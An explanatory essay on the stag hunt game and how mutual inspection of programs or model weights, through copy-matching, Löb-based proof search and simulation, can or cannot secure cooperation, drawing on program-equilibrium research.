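# Mutual inspection of code or weights as a way to secure cooperation in stag hunts

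## What a stag hunt is and why players choose the safe option

A stag hunt is a game in which two players do best by cooperating and neither gains by betraying the other, but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. Each player also has a safe option, worth less than joint cooperation. A player who isn't confident enough that the partner will cooperate takes the safe option, and the partner, reasoning the same way, takes it too. People can talk to each other or rely on reputation to reduce this doubt. Computer programs can also read each other before acting. Whether reading can remove the doubt depends partly on what the players are unsure about and how confident they must be before cooperation becomes the better choice.

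The name comes from a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1754). Some hunters are after a deer, which they will catch only if each of them keeps to his post. When a hare comes within reach of one hunter, he chases it without a thought for the others, and they lose the deer. Rousseau's hunter is more short-sighted than distrustful, and van Damme and Carlsson (1993) concede in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* that Rousseau credits his hunters with much less rationality than they assume in their own analysis. In the modern game, the hunters think ahead but are unsure what the others will do. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2004) gives the game simple payoffs in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*. Two hunters choose at the same time. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the partner does, while one who chooses stag gets 4 if the partner also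 chooses stag and 0 otherwise.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Two of the four cells are Nash equilibria, meaning neither player gains by switching alone. If both hunt stag, a player who switches to hare gets 3 instead of 4. If both hunt hare, a player who switches to stag gets 0 instead of 3. In the other two cells, either player would gain by switching alone.

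The payoffs alone therefore don't determine the outcome, and game theorists have two ways of ranking the equilibria. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player more than any other equilibrium does, and in this game it is the one where both hunt stag. The risk-dominant equilibrium, in a two-by-two game, is the one with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone. A player who deviates when both hunt stag loses 4 − 3 = 1, so the product is 1. A player who deviates when both hunt hare loses 3 − 0 = 3, so the product is 9, and hare is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game, comparing these products gives the same answer as asking which option is better for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose either. For that player, stag is worth 2 on average and hare is worth 3.

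### How much assurance a player needs

Let *p* be the probability that the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag is then worth 4*p* on average, and hunting hare is worth 3, so stag is the better choice only when *p* is above 3/4, the assurance threshold. This threshold is demanding. A player who sees a 70% chance that the partner will cooperate is fairly trusting, but should still hunt hare, because stag is worth only 2.8. Neither hunter has to be hostile or confused about the payoffs for this to happen. They only have to doubt what the other will do, which Crawford (2017), in *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication*, calls strategic uncertainty.

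Some stag hunts are easier than this one. Van Damme and Carlsson set the payoff of a successful stag hunt at 1 and the payoff of hare at *x*, between 0 and 1, so the threshold is *x*. Hare is risk-dominant when *x* is above one half. If the payoff of hare in the main table were 1 instead of 3, the threshold would fall to 1/4, stag would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and even a rather suspicious hunter would choose it. Skyrms takes from David Hume the point that a thousand people will find it far harder than two to carry out a project that any one of them can ruin. If ten hunters were all needed and chose independently, each would have to be about 97% sure of every one of the other nine to reach the main table's threshold of 3/4.

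The game theorist Robert Aumann gave the game slightly different payoffs in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), and the difference matters a lot for inspection.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Hunt hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

This game has the same two equilibria. A player who deviates alone loses 9 − 8 = 1 at the stag equilibrium and 7 − 0 = 7 at the hare equilibrium, so the products of the two players' losses are 1 and 49. If *p* is the probability that the other player chooses stag, stag is the better choice when 9*p* > 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or *p* > 7/8. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) gives the same figure.

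The higher threshold matters less than the other change, which is that a hare hunter now benefits when the partner hunts stag. In the main table a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the partner does. In Aumann's table a hare hunter gets 8 if the partner hunts stag and 7 if the partner also hunts hare, a difference Skyrms suggests thinking of as less competition for the hares. A player who has decided to hunt hare therefore still wants the partner to hunt stag, and would promise to do the same, which is why Aumann thought such promises uninformative. A hare hunter could also gain that extra 1 by passing for a stag hunter, which would gain nothing in the main table, so anyone who inspects a partner under Aumann's payoffs has to allow for disguise.

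### The difference from a prisoner's dilemma

Most discussion of cooperation starts from the prisoner's dilemma, whose lessons do not apply to the stag hunt. In Skyrms's version of the dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and when only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. A player therefore does better by defecting whether the partner cooperates (3 instead of 2) or defects (1 instead of 0). If the partner's choice is fixed, information about it cannot make cooperation worthwhile. Cooperation in the dilemma needs enforcement that penalizes defection or removes the option. In a stag hunt, a player who is certain that the partner will cooperate wants to cooperate too, so this belief is enough without enforcement.

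Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the social contract*, uses two men in a rowboat to distinguish a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma. If they sit side by side with one oar each, they are in a stag hunt, because a man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles. If each has a pair of oars and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake, each would row whether or not the other did. Without the dinner, but with the same oars, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each man does better to rest whatever the other does.

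In practice the two games are often linked. Skyrms takes the prisoner's dilemma above and supposes that after every round there is a 60% chance of another. He allows two strategies, one that always defects and one that cooperates until the partner defects and never cooperates again. Over the expected number of rounds, two conditional cooperators get 5 each and two constant defectors get 2.5 each. When the strategies meet, the defector gets 4.5 and the cooperator 1.5. These payoffs form a stag hunt with an assurance threshold of 2/3. The threat of losing future cooperation gives players a reason to cooperate with a conditional cooperator, but they still have to judge whether their partner is one. The payoffs resemble Aumann's table rather than the main one, because a constant defector does much better against a conditional cooperator (4.5) than against another defector (2.5). Players in stag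 hunts that arise this way therefore have something to gain by looking trustworthy.

### Why theorists expect hare under doubt

Players may choose the safe option even when both can see that stag is better for both. Van Damme and Carlsson report that many game theorists would argue that such players will both choose stag, and object that this comes close to assuming that the pair reasons as a single agent. They test intuition with a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Accepting makes sense only if you are more than 90% sure the stranger will accept, and Van Damme and Carlsson suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking it over.

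John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance in a 1988 book, deriving it from the beliefs players might hold before they know which equilibrium to expect. They imagined an outside observer who doesn't know how likely each hunter thinks it is that the partner will hunt stag, and so treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. A hunter goes for stag only if that probability is above 3/4, so the observer expects stag a quarter of the time. Against a partner who hunts stag a quarter of the time, stag is worth 1 and hare is worth 3. Harsanyi and Selten still favoured stag because they ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, although van Damme and Carlsson note that they knew the justification was questionable. Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, gave up payoff dominance and kept only risk dominance.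 Charness quotes a passage in which Harsanyi credits Aumann's arguments for the change.

Van Damme and Carlsson give another argument for taking the hare, which needs only a slight doubt about the payoffs. Suppose that the value of a hare varies from hunt to hunt and that each hunter estimates it with a small error. A hunter whose estimate is above 4 takes the hare whatever the partner does. A hunter whose estimate is 4 or slightly below also takes it. The partner's estimate is about as likely to be higher as lower, so the partner will take the hare at least half the time, and hunting stag is worth at most about 2. Hare is then the right choice for a hunter with a slightly lower estimate, who may be paired with a partner like this one, and the argument repeats until the estimate reaches 2. A mirror-image argument, starting from worthless hares, shows that hunters with estimates below 2 choose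 stag. When a hare is worth 3, both hunters take the hare, however small the errors are.

This result depends on the hunters being unsure of something they share. Van Damme and Carlsson also analyze a case in which each hunter has an independent chance of meeting an unusually tempting hare. With the payoffs in the main table, both hunting stag is then still an equilibrium as long as that chance is no more than 1/4.

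Players who learn over many rounds also tend to end up hunting hare. In a large population playing the main game, stag spreads when more than 75% of players hunt it, and hare spreads when fewer do. If players occasionally make mistakes, an all-stag population switches to hare when a little over a quarter of them err at the same time, but switching back takes simultaneous errors by three quarters. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, proved that in large populations playing symmetric two-by-two games like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium survives in the long run.

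People in laboratories mostly end up hunting hare too, though many start with stag. When Charness had students play for ten times Aumann's payoffs, with no messages allowed, 71% of choices were hare and both players hunted stag only 17% of the time. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports on two games. Without communication, pairs reached the stag equilibrium 2% of the time when hare paid a fixed amount, and 5.5% of the time when, as in Aumann's table, hare paid more against a stag hunter. Across Charness's three versions of the game, stag fell from 55–60% of choices in the first two rounds to 35–40% in the last two. Skyrms also cites a series of experiments in which stag was the most common opening choice. Many people seem to start with stag and give up after a few partners hunt hare.

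### Code, weights and provenance

Knowing how the partner decides could raise a hunter's confidence above the threshold for hunting stag. Inspection is any way of getting that knowledge before acting. If the partner is software, there are three different things to inspect, and which of them a player can see matters a great deal.

Source code is the text of a program. A very simple player might be a program that hunts stag if its partner's code is identical to its own and hunts hare otherwise. Anyone who reads that code knows what the program will do against any given partner. Long programs can be very hard to follow, and there is no general method for answering some questions about them, but their code still contains the decision rule.

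A neural network also has source code, but reading it reveals very little about the network's choices. The code describes how to multiply and add numbers in a certain order. The network's output for a given input also depends on its weights, the numerical values adjusted during training, and a large language model has billions of them. Two models with identical code but different weights can make opposite choices in the stag hunt. A player who has the partner's weights can run a copy to see what it chooses, or study the patterns of activity inside it, but the weights contain no explicit rule for when the model hunts stag.

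Provenance is the record of how a model was made, covering its base model, data, training procedure and any later changes. It is indirect evidence of what the partner will choose. A player with the same base model and training as its partner has some reason to expect the partner to behave as it does, even if nobody can say what rule either follows. But the training record is separate from the model, so a player can have a full and honest record and still be unable to tell whether it belongs to this partner. A player can also have a perfect copy of the partner's weights without knowing how they were produced.

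## The case that reading a partner's program supplies the missing assurance

Aumann thought that, under his payoffs, an agreement to hunt stag would be worthless even between two hunters who would both rather share a stag. A hunter who plans to hunt hare gains 1 if the partner hunts stag, so he promises to hunt stag as readily as a hunter who means it. Aumann concluded, in a passage that Charness quotes, that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

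Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reply by distinguishing two properties of a message. A message is self-committing if a speaker who expects the listener to believe it then has a reason to act on it. It is self-signalling if she wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma has neither property. In Aumann's game, "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, since a hunter who expects her partner to believe her gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, but it isn't self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin accept that Aumann's argument has force but still suspect that talk would do much to help the hunters coordinate, and in laboratory tests it often does. An earlier remark by Farrell, which Charness also quotes, shows that the disagreement depends on timing. Aumann's criticism is compelling if a hunter chooses her move before she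 speaks, but the matter is much less clear if she speaks before she chooses.

In the main table a hare hunter has no such motive to lie. Aumann's argument applies only to players who strictly prefer one choice by their partner, a condition that Clark and colleagues also single out. But a hare hunter has no motive to be honest either. Even a speaker who honestly promises to hunt stag should keep her word only if she is more than 75% sure that the listener believed her and will hunt stag too.

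### From promises to programs

Promising to hunt stag and hunting it are separate acts, so a hunter can do one without the other. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004) builds on an idea credited there to John von Neumann, that a program is both a list of instructions for a computer and a file that other programs can read. If the partner reads the same file that the computer later runs, a player who wants to pass for a stag hunter has to submit a program that hunts stag. Submitting the file settles both the words and the choice, so Farrell's question about which came first no longer arises. A programmer can still write "this program hunts stag" in a comment at the top, but that is only talk, and a reader can ignore it and go by the instructions.

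A program can also make a conditional offer. If two people each say "I'll hunt stag if you will," both may be willing but wait for the other to start. Tennenholtz points out that a programming language gives this offer an exact meaning, so one can work out what happens when both players make it.

In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the text of the other player's program and outputs an action, here stag or hare. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, write run(π‖π′) for the action π takes after reading π′. A player who submits π against π′ gets the stag hunt payoff for the pair of actions run(π‖π′) and run(π′‖π). A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player gains by submitting a different one. Every program must stop and output an action. Tennenholtz ensures this with a language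 that has no loops, and he assigns a malformed program a payoff worse than any in the game.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to the 1980s, when the economist Ken Binmore imagined players as computing machines that exchange their code before play, though he still thought it irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Ariel Rubinstein took up the idea in a 1998 book. Tennenholtz, who had in mind software agents such as eBay's bidding proxies, later defined program equilibrium and proved a general theorem about it.

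According to that theorem, program equilibria can yield any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing independently, provided no player gets less than the others could hold them to. This makes cooperation an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma even when the game is played only once. In the main stag hunt, a player can always secure 3, so program equilibria give each player between 3 and 4. Both hunting stag was already an equilibrium, and both hunting hare remains one. Reading code therefore can't make a better outcome available to the hunters, and can help them only by showing each hunter what the other will do.

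### Four programs

The simplest candidate is a program that hunts stag whatever its partner's program is. A partner who reads its code can be certain it will hunt stag, and a partner who wants the stag needs no other assurance. However, the player who submits this program gets 0 against any program that hunts hare.

The copy-matcher adapts McAfee and Howard's program to the stag hunt. It compares its partner's code with its own, hunts stag if the two are identical and otherwise hunts hare, so it never hunts stag alone. But it recognizes few partners. If two programmers write the same rule with different variable names, each program finds a mismatch and both hunt hare. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs belong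 on it.

The proof-based conditional stag program, or proof searcher, bases its choice on what the partner will do instead of how its code is written. It searches for a mathematical proof that the partner's program will hunt stag against it. The programmer limits the length of the proofs it considers, and this limit is called the proof budget. The proof searcher hunts stag if it finds a proof within the limit and hare if it doesn't. A short proof exists for the always-stag program, since its code contains only one possible action, so both hunt stag if the budget is sufficient. No proof exists for a program that always hunts hare, because the statement to be proved is false, so both hunt hare.

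A program could run its partner's program instead of proving things about it, but if both programs start this way, each run starts another and neither program reaches an answer. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that simulates its partner only some of the time. In a stag hunt, this simulator hunts stag with a small probability ε without running the partner's program. Otherwise, it runs the partner's program with the simulator's own code as input and copies the resulting action.

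Suppose that ε is 1% and two simulators meet. The first draws a random number and, 99 times out of 100, simulates the second. The simulated program makes its own draw and will probably start another simulation. Eventually one of these nested programs lands on the 1% chance and returns stag. Each program above it copies that answer, so the first simulator hunts stag. This takes 99 nested simulations on average. Oesterheld likens the method to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

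Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider simulation more practical than proof. Proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, but a program can still run the network. However, the simulator occasionally cooperates blindly, which lowers its payoff against a partner that always hunts hare. If it hunts stag alone 1% of the time, its average payoff falls from 3 to 2.97. Reducing ε to 0.1% cuts the loss to 0.003 but raises the average number of nested simulations to 999.

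### Why two proof searchers both hunt stag

When two proof searchers meet, each hunts stag only if it finds a proof that the other will, and the result isn't obvious. Since the other's choice depends on its own search, each search seems to require proofs about proofs without end, so that both reach their limit and both programs hunt hare. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report putting the equivalent question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members over several talks. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, roughly 95% guessed that the search would fail.

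Both searches succeed if the budget is large enough, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that if a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove the sentence "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", then it can also prove X itself. A consistent system of this kind can't prove that sentence for every X, even though anyone who trusts the system believes that whatever it proves is true. If X is a contradiction, for example, the sentence amounts to a claim that the system is consistent, which Gödel had already shown such a system cannot prove.

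For most statements, a proof has no influence on the facts. Whether a number is prime doesn't depend on anyone having proved it. The actions of two proof searchers do depend on proofs, because each program is written to hunt stag when it finds one. Let A be the statement that the first program hunts stag against the second, and B the statement that the second hunts stag against the first. Write □A for "there is a proof of A". Barasz and colleagues then need only three steps:

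1. The second program's code gives □A → B, and the first program's code gives □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" also yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore find a proof, and both programs hunt stag. The argument depends on what the programs do rather than on their exact code, so it works for programs written in different languages. It also allows for some differences between the formal systems in which they search.

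The endless regress disappears because the proof can refer to itself. Critch and colleagues explain this with a sentence, Ψ, that reads roughly: if the programs verify this sentence, both will hunt stag. Suppose the programs verify Ψ. They can then verify that they have done so, and from these two facts they can verify that both will hunt stag. Verifying this makes them hunt stag. So if the programs verify Ψ, both hunt stag, which is Ψ itself. This reasoning is a finite proof of Ψ. Once a program has that proof, it can conclude that both will hunt stag.

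Löb's theorem can also lead to hare, though, depending on what the programs do when they find no proof. Critch and colleagues describe a more trusting program, which in the stag hunt would hunt stag unless it found a proof that its partner will hunt hare. Two of these both hunt hare, by the same argument with the actions exchanged. A proof that they will hunt hare would make them do it, so such a proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues later solved the open problem of what happens when a trusting program meets a proof searcher, proving that the proof searcher defects and the trusting program cooperates. In the stag hunt, the proof searcher gets 3 and the trusting program gets 0.

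These results come from the prisoner's dilemma, but they carry over to the stag hunt because the programs never refer to the payoffs and so behave the same when "stag" replaces "cooperate" and "hare" replaces "defect". Duclaux and colleagues worked within one explicit formal system, arithmetic with two extra symbols for the actions, and had the proof assistant Lean check every step. The Lean code runs to about 159,000 lines, most of it written by AI agents. It confirms that a proof searcher never cooperates with a partner that defects, at any budget, and that with a sufficiently large budget it cooperates with its own copy and with an unconditional cooperator. The earlier proofs also assumed a bound on how much work a system needs to check its own proofs. Duclaux and colleagues use a weaker bound, which they prove their system meets. Hand arguments in this area do go wrong, and one of the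 worked examples in Critch and colleagues, about a different program, turned out to be false.

The theorem shows that some budget is sufficient for two proof searchers, but it doesn't calculate how large that budget must be. Critch and colleagues illustrate why size matters with a limit of ten characters, which is too short to prove even that a constant program is constant. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, the search would find that proof. The time needed to search all possible proofs alphabetically also grows exponentially with their length, and Duclaux and colleagues call such a search computationally impractical. They established what the programs do by reasoning about them, without running the searches. Critch and colleagues answer that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If the right proof is first on the list, both programs finish in a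 fraction of a second.

Raising the search limit doesn't solve every case. Some partners cooperate only because their own search has failed, and a proof that a search failed can be longer than the limit allows. Duclaux and colleagues show that whether a proof searcher recognizes certain partners of this kind depends on an open question about the length of proofs. A proof searcher that fails to recognize a willing stag hunter gets 3 instead of 4, and its partner gets 0.

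The method can also work without certainty about the partner's action. Critch and colleagues describe a program that looks for a proof that its partner will cooperate with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q*. If *q* is 0.9 and two copies make independent random draws, both hunt stag 81% of the time. Each then earns 3.54 on average in the main table, still more than from hunting hare.

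### What each program earns

Each cell gives the row program's payoff against the column program, using the main table's payoffs and assuming a large enough proof budget. The table also includes a program that always hunts hare, for comparison.

| | Always stag | Copy-matcher | Proof searcher | Simulator | Always hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stag | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Copy-matcher | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
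| Proof searcher | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Simulator | 4 | 3 − 3ε | 4 | 4 | 3 − 3ε |
| Always hare | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The least obvious entry is the 4 that a proof searcher and a simulator each get from the other. Oesterheld (2022) derives the equivalent result for the prisoner's dilemma in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, ignoring the limit on proof length. If there is a proof that the simulator will hunt stag, the proof searcher hunts stag. If the proof searcher hunts stag, so does the simulator, because the simulator either copies its partner or hunts stag anyway. A proof that the simulator hunts stag would therefore lead it to do so, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Two programmers who chose different methods can thus catch the stag, whereas a copy-matcher succeeds only with a copy of itself.

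A player who submits the proof searcher instead of the always-hare program earns at least as much against every partner in the table. The same is true against any other partner, as long as the proof system proves only true statements. If the proof searcher finds a proof that its partner will hunt stag, it hunts stag and gets 4. Otherwise it hunts hare and gets 3, the same as the always-hare program. This comparison ignores the time and computation the search takes.

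This reduces how much trust a player needs. A player who submits a proof searcher earns 3 + *q* on average, where *q* is the chance that the partner's program will hunt stag against it and that the search will prove this. The proof searcher therefore does better than the always-hare program if *q* is above zero, whereas a player who has to pick an action does better by hunting stag only if the chance that the partner will hunt stag is above 3/4. A player who expects one partner in a hundred to submit a suitable program gains 0.01 on average by submitting a proof searcher. For the simulator with ε at 1%, the required chance is about 3%.

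Under Aumann's payoffs the case is strong but no longer holds for every partner. Two proof searchers get 9 each, and a player who submits the always-hare program against a proof searcher gets 7, because the proof searcher hunts hare too. That player can't get the extra 1 that Aumann's hare hunter hoped to gain by lying. But Duclaux and colleagues' collection includes a program that cooperates with everyone except the proof searcher. Against that partner a proof searcher would get 7, while the always-hare program would get 8. Such a partner does no harm under the payoffs in the main table.

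### What the stag hunt makes easier

In the prisoner's dilemma, programs that read each other can sustain cooperation only by threatening defection. Tennenholtz's proof for the copy-matching program depends on this threat, because a player who submits any other program meets defection and ends up worse off. In the stag hunt, two players who both submit the always-stag program are already in equilibrium, although neither program reads anything or would respond if the other player switched to hare. Hunting hare against a hare hunter is the best response, not a punishment.

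In Oesterheld's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4. A constant defector who meets a simulator gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 3ε on average. The simulator therefore deters defection only if ε is below 2/3, since above that the defector averages more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. No such limit applies in the main stag hunt, because no program can earn more than the 4 it gets by hunting stag.

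Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also collapses if players can cheat unseen. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can replace any program with another that looks the same to the partner but takes a different action. They prove that the equilibria without randomization then have the same outcomes as those of the original game. That leaves only mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but both stag and hare in the stag hunt. The ability to make hidden changes can destroy the assurance that reading provides, but it doesn't give a player in the main stag hunt any reason to make them.

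In the prisoner's dilemma, the proof searcher cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could earn more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, so they designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the partner would defect against a constant defector. This second proof is harder to obtain because it often has to establish that the partner's own search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues found that when proofs have a limited length, whether two PrudentBots cooperate depends on the same open question about proof lengths. The flaw also disappears in the stag hunt, where the proof searcher is right to cooperate with an unconditional stag hunter, so players don't need the second proof.

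Simulation can also help in larger hunts. Cooper and colleagues point out that if three players each simulate both of the others, every simulation starts almost two more on average, so the number of simulations keeps growing. A program could instead simulate one of the others at random, but in some games this fails because the program can't identify which of them defected first and so can't punish the right one. In a stag hunt that needs all three hunters, it makes no difference who went after a hare. If one hunter always hunts hare and the other two submit programs that simulate one of the others at random, with ε at 1%, each of those programs hunts hare about 98% of the time.

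The stag hunt also removes a difficulty with how Critch and colleagues propose to apply these results. They imagine two institutions that inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, and then sign a "cooperative affidavit" predicting that both will cooperate. The prediction is true because each institution has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. The affidavit isn't a contract, and nobody enforces it. Something would have to hold each institution to its policy in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt each would follow it even if free to drop it.

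## The case that inspection leaves the choice between stag and hare open

Two proof searchers catch the stag, but only if both players submit one. Players choose their programs before the programs read each other, and a player who expects her partner to submit an always-hare program gains nothing by submitting a cleverer one. Players who were unsure what their partners would do may now just be unsure which program their partners will submit. On this view, inspection gives players a new way to reach the stag equilibrium without giving them a reason to expect that they will reach it.

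### Why always hunting hare remains stable

Suppose both players submit the always-hare program. If one of them switches to a different program, her partner's program will still hunt hare, whatever code it reads. She therefore gets 0 if her new program hunts stag and 3 if it hunts hare, which is no better than the 3 she already had. The same is true for her partner, so the two programs are in equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if two actions form a Nash equilibrium, so do two programs that always take those actions.

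They also prove the result for players with only partial information about their partner's code. In this version, each program receives a list of the programs its partner might be, with a probability for each, instead of the partner's code. A list with a single entry is equivalent to reading the code, while a longer one might cover every model in the same family. An always-hare program ignores the list just as it ignored the code, so the proof is the same at every level of transparency.

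Conversely, two programs that each always take one action are in equilibrium only if those actions are a Nash equilibrium of the game without inspection. Two always-cooperate programs are therefore never in equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, a pair of always-stag programs and a pair of always-hare programs are both in equilibrium, however much of each other's code the players can see.

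Inspection does make the hare equilibrium less secure, though. Without programs, a hunter who switches from hare to stag on her own drops from 3 to 0. With programs, she can switch to a proof searcher and still get 3. Her partner then has a reason to switch too, because an always-stag program would earn him 4 against her proof searcher. In the main table, two programs that hunt hare against each other are in equilibrium only if neither would join any other program in a stag hunt. Otherwise one player could submit that other program and get 4.

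But a player who is certain that her partner will submit the always-hare program is indifferent between that program and a proof searcher, so she has no reason to switch. If writing or running the proof searcher reduces her payoff even slightly, she will prefer the always-hare program.

### What the folk theorem allows

Tennenholtz's general theorem about program equilibrium is a folk theorem, which describes every payoff players could get in some equilibrium. By this theorem, the hunters in the main stag hunt can get any average payoffs they could reach by choosing independently, as long as each gets at least 3. As Cooper and colleagues state the theorem, no other payoffs are possible in a program equilibrium.

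Let the first hunter hunt stag with probability *a* and the second with probability *b*. The first earns 3 + *a*(4*b* − 3) on average, and the second earns 3 + *b*(4*a* − 3). Both get at least 3 only if neither ever hunts stag or if each hunts it at least three quarters of the time. If both hunt stag with the same probability, each hunter's average payoff rises from 3 when that probability is 3/4 to 4 when it is 1, and the theorem allows every value in between.

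A program could hunt stag 90% of the time against an exact copy of itself and always hunt hare against anything else. Two copies earn 3.54 each, and a player who submits any other program gets at most 3, so neither has a reason to switch. In the ordinary stag hunt, both players hunting stag 90% of the time would not be an equilibrium, because either could earn 3.6 by hunting it every time. The theorem also allows unequal arrangements, such as one program hunting stag every time and the other three times in four, for average payoffs of 3 and 3.75.

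The ordinary game has three equilibria: both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability 3/4 and earns 3. Letting programs read each other keeps the first two and adds infinitely many others. It is hard to see why anyone would write the 90% program, but the theorem gives no reason to expect either that program or the pair that earns 4.

More robust programs don't narrow the range of possible payoffs much. Cooper and colleagues prove a similar theorem for programs that simulate each other and can read a shared source of random numbers. Such programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than she could secure alone, including payoffs that depend on a shared coin toss. In the stag hunt, this again covers every symmetric payoff above 3, up to 4. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't sustain every payoff the original theorem allows, but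 both players hunting hare remains possible because programs that always hunt hare don't need to simulate each other.

### Programs that reason their way to hare

Players who want the stag can also miss it because of what their programs do when they find no proof. The trusting program hunts stag unless it can prove that its partner will hunt hare. Critch and colleagues prove that it never hunts hare against a partner that hunts stag, and they report that many readers expect it to reach cooperation more easily than the wary proof searcher.

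Yet two trusting programs both hunt hare if their proof budget is large enough, because Löb's theorem guarantees a proof that they will. Each player gets a payoff of 3, even though each submitted a program that was set up to hunt stag and had no built-in preference for hare.

More thorough inspection makes the outcome worse here. With a budget of ten characters, a trusting program can't prove anything about its partner, so two of them hunt stag and get 4 each. With a sufficiently large budget, each proves that the other will hunt hare, so both hunt hare. Critch and colleagues think something similar could happen to institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other. If each would defect once it could confidently predict the other's defection, opening their books could lead both to make that prediction and defect. They advise such institutions to adopt the proof searcher's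 policy, which is to cooperate on evidence that the other will cooperate, before they reveal their inner workings.

A trusting program does even worse against a proof searcher, because it hunts stag alone and gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues prove this by symmetry. Exchanging "stag" and "hare" everywhere in the proof searcher's code produces the trusting program, and the same exchange turns any valid proof in their formal system into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite choices. A proof searcher never hunts stag alone, so the trusting program must be the one that does. This holds at every proof budget, so a more powerful search wouldn't help the trusting program.

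A cautious program can also go wrong. A programmer who worries about being left alone with the stag might write a program that hunts hare if it can prove "if I hunt stag, my partner will hunt hare", and hunts stag otherwise. Critch and colleagues thought this program would hunt stag with a partner that always hunts stag. Duclaux and colleagues show that this is wrong, because the program hunts hare with any partner if its budget is large enough.

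Logicians count an "if" sentence as true whenever its first half is false. If the program is going to hunt hare, "if I hunt stag" is false, so the whole sentence is true whatever the partner does. A proof that the program will hunt hare therefore also proves the sentence the program is trying to prove, and finding that proof makes it hunt hare. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so the program hunts hare. The more hopeful version, which hunts stag if it can prove "if I hunt stag, my partner will too", does not have this problem. Two copies of it hunt stag together, and so do one copy and a proof searcher.

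One strong reply is that these programs are badly designed, and that players who understand Löb's theorem will submit proof searchers, which do hunt stag with each other. But a trusting program does better against some partners. If a partner will hunt stag but its code is too tangled for a proof to fit within the budget, a trusting program gets 4 and a proof searcher gets 3. Which program is better depends on which partners a player expects to meet, and she can't settle that by reading code before she submits her own.

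### Willing partners with incompatible code

Copy-matchers fail when their code differs even trivially. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one of them is enough to make the other reject it, and both then hunt hare.

This outcome isn't an equilibrium, because either player could raise her payoff from 3 to 4 by submitting a copy of the other's program. But if both do this at once, they swap programs and still don't match. Two trusting programs aren't in equilibrium either, because a player could get 4 by replacing hers with one that always plays stag. Players can therefore end up with hare even when their programs aren't in equilibrium, just by guessing wrong about what the other will submit.

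Research on program games has mostly studied which pairs of programs are in equilibrium, and less often whether players will arrive at such a pair. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) drop the assumption that they will. Each player submits whatever program is best given her beliefs about the partner's program, and those beliefs may be wrong. In the paper's example, two people send AI assistants to schedule a meeting, and each prefers a different time. Each expects the other's program to give way to a firm demand, so both submit programs that insist on their own time, and the meeting never happens. Each program can read the other, but neither has instructions for handling a clash.

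DiGiovanni and colleagues propose adding such an instruction. Each program contains a default program and a rule for choosing which better outcomes it would accept instead. The two programs first work out what their defaults would do against each other. If there is a better outcome that both would accept, they switch to it. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

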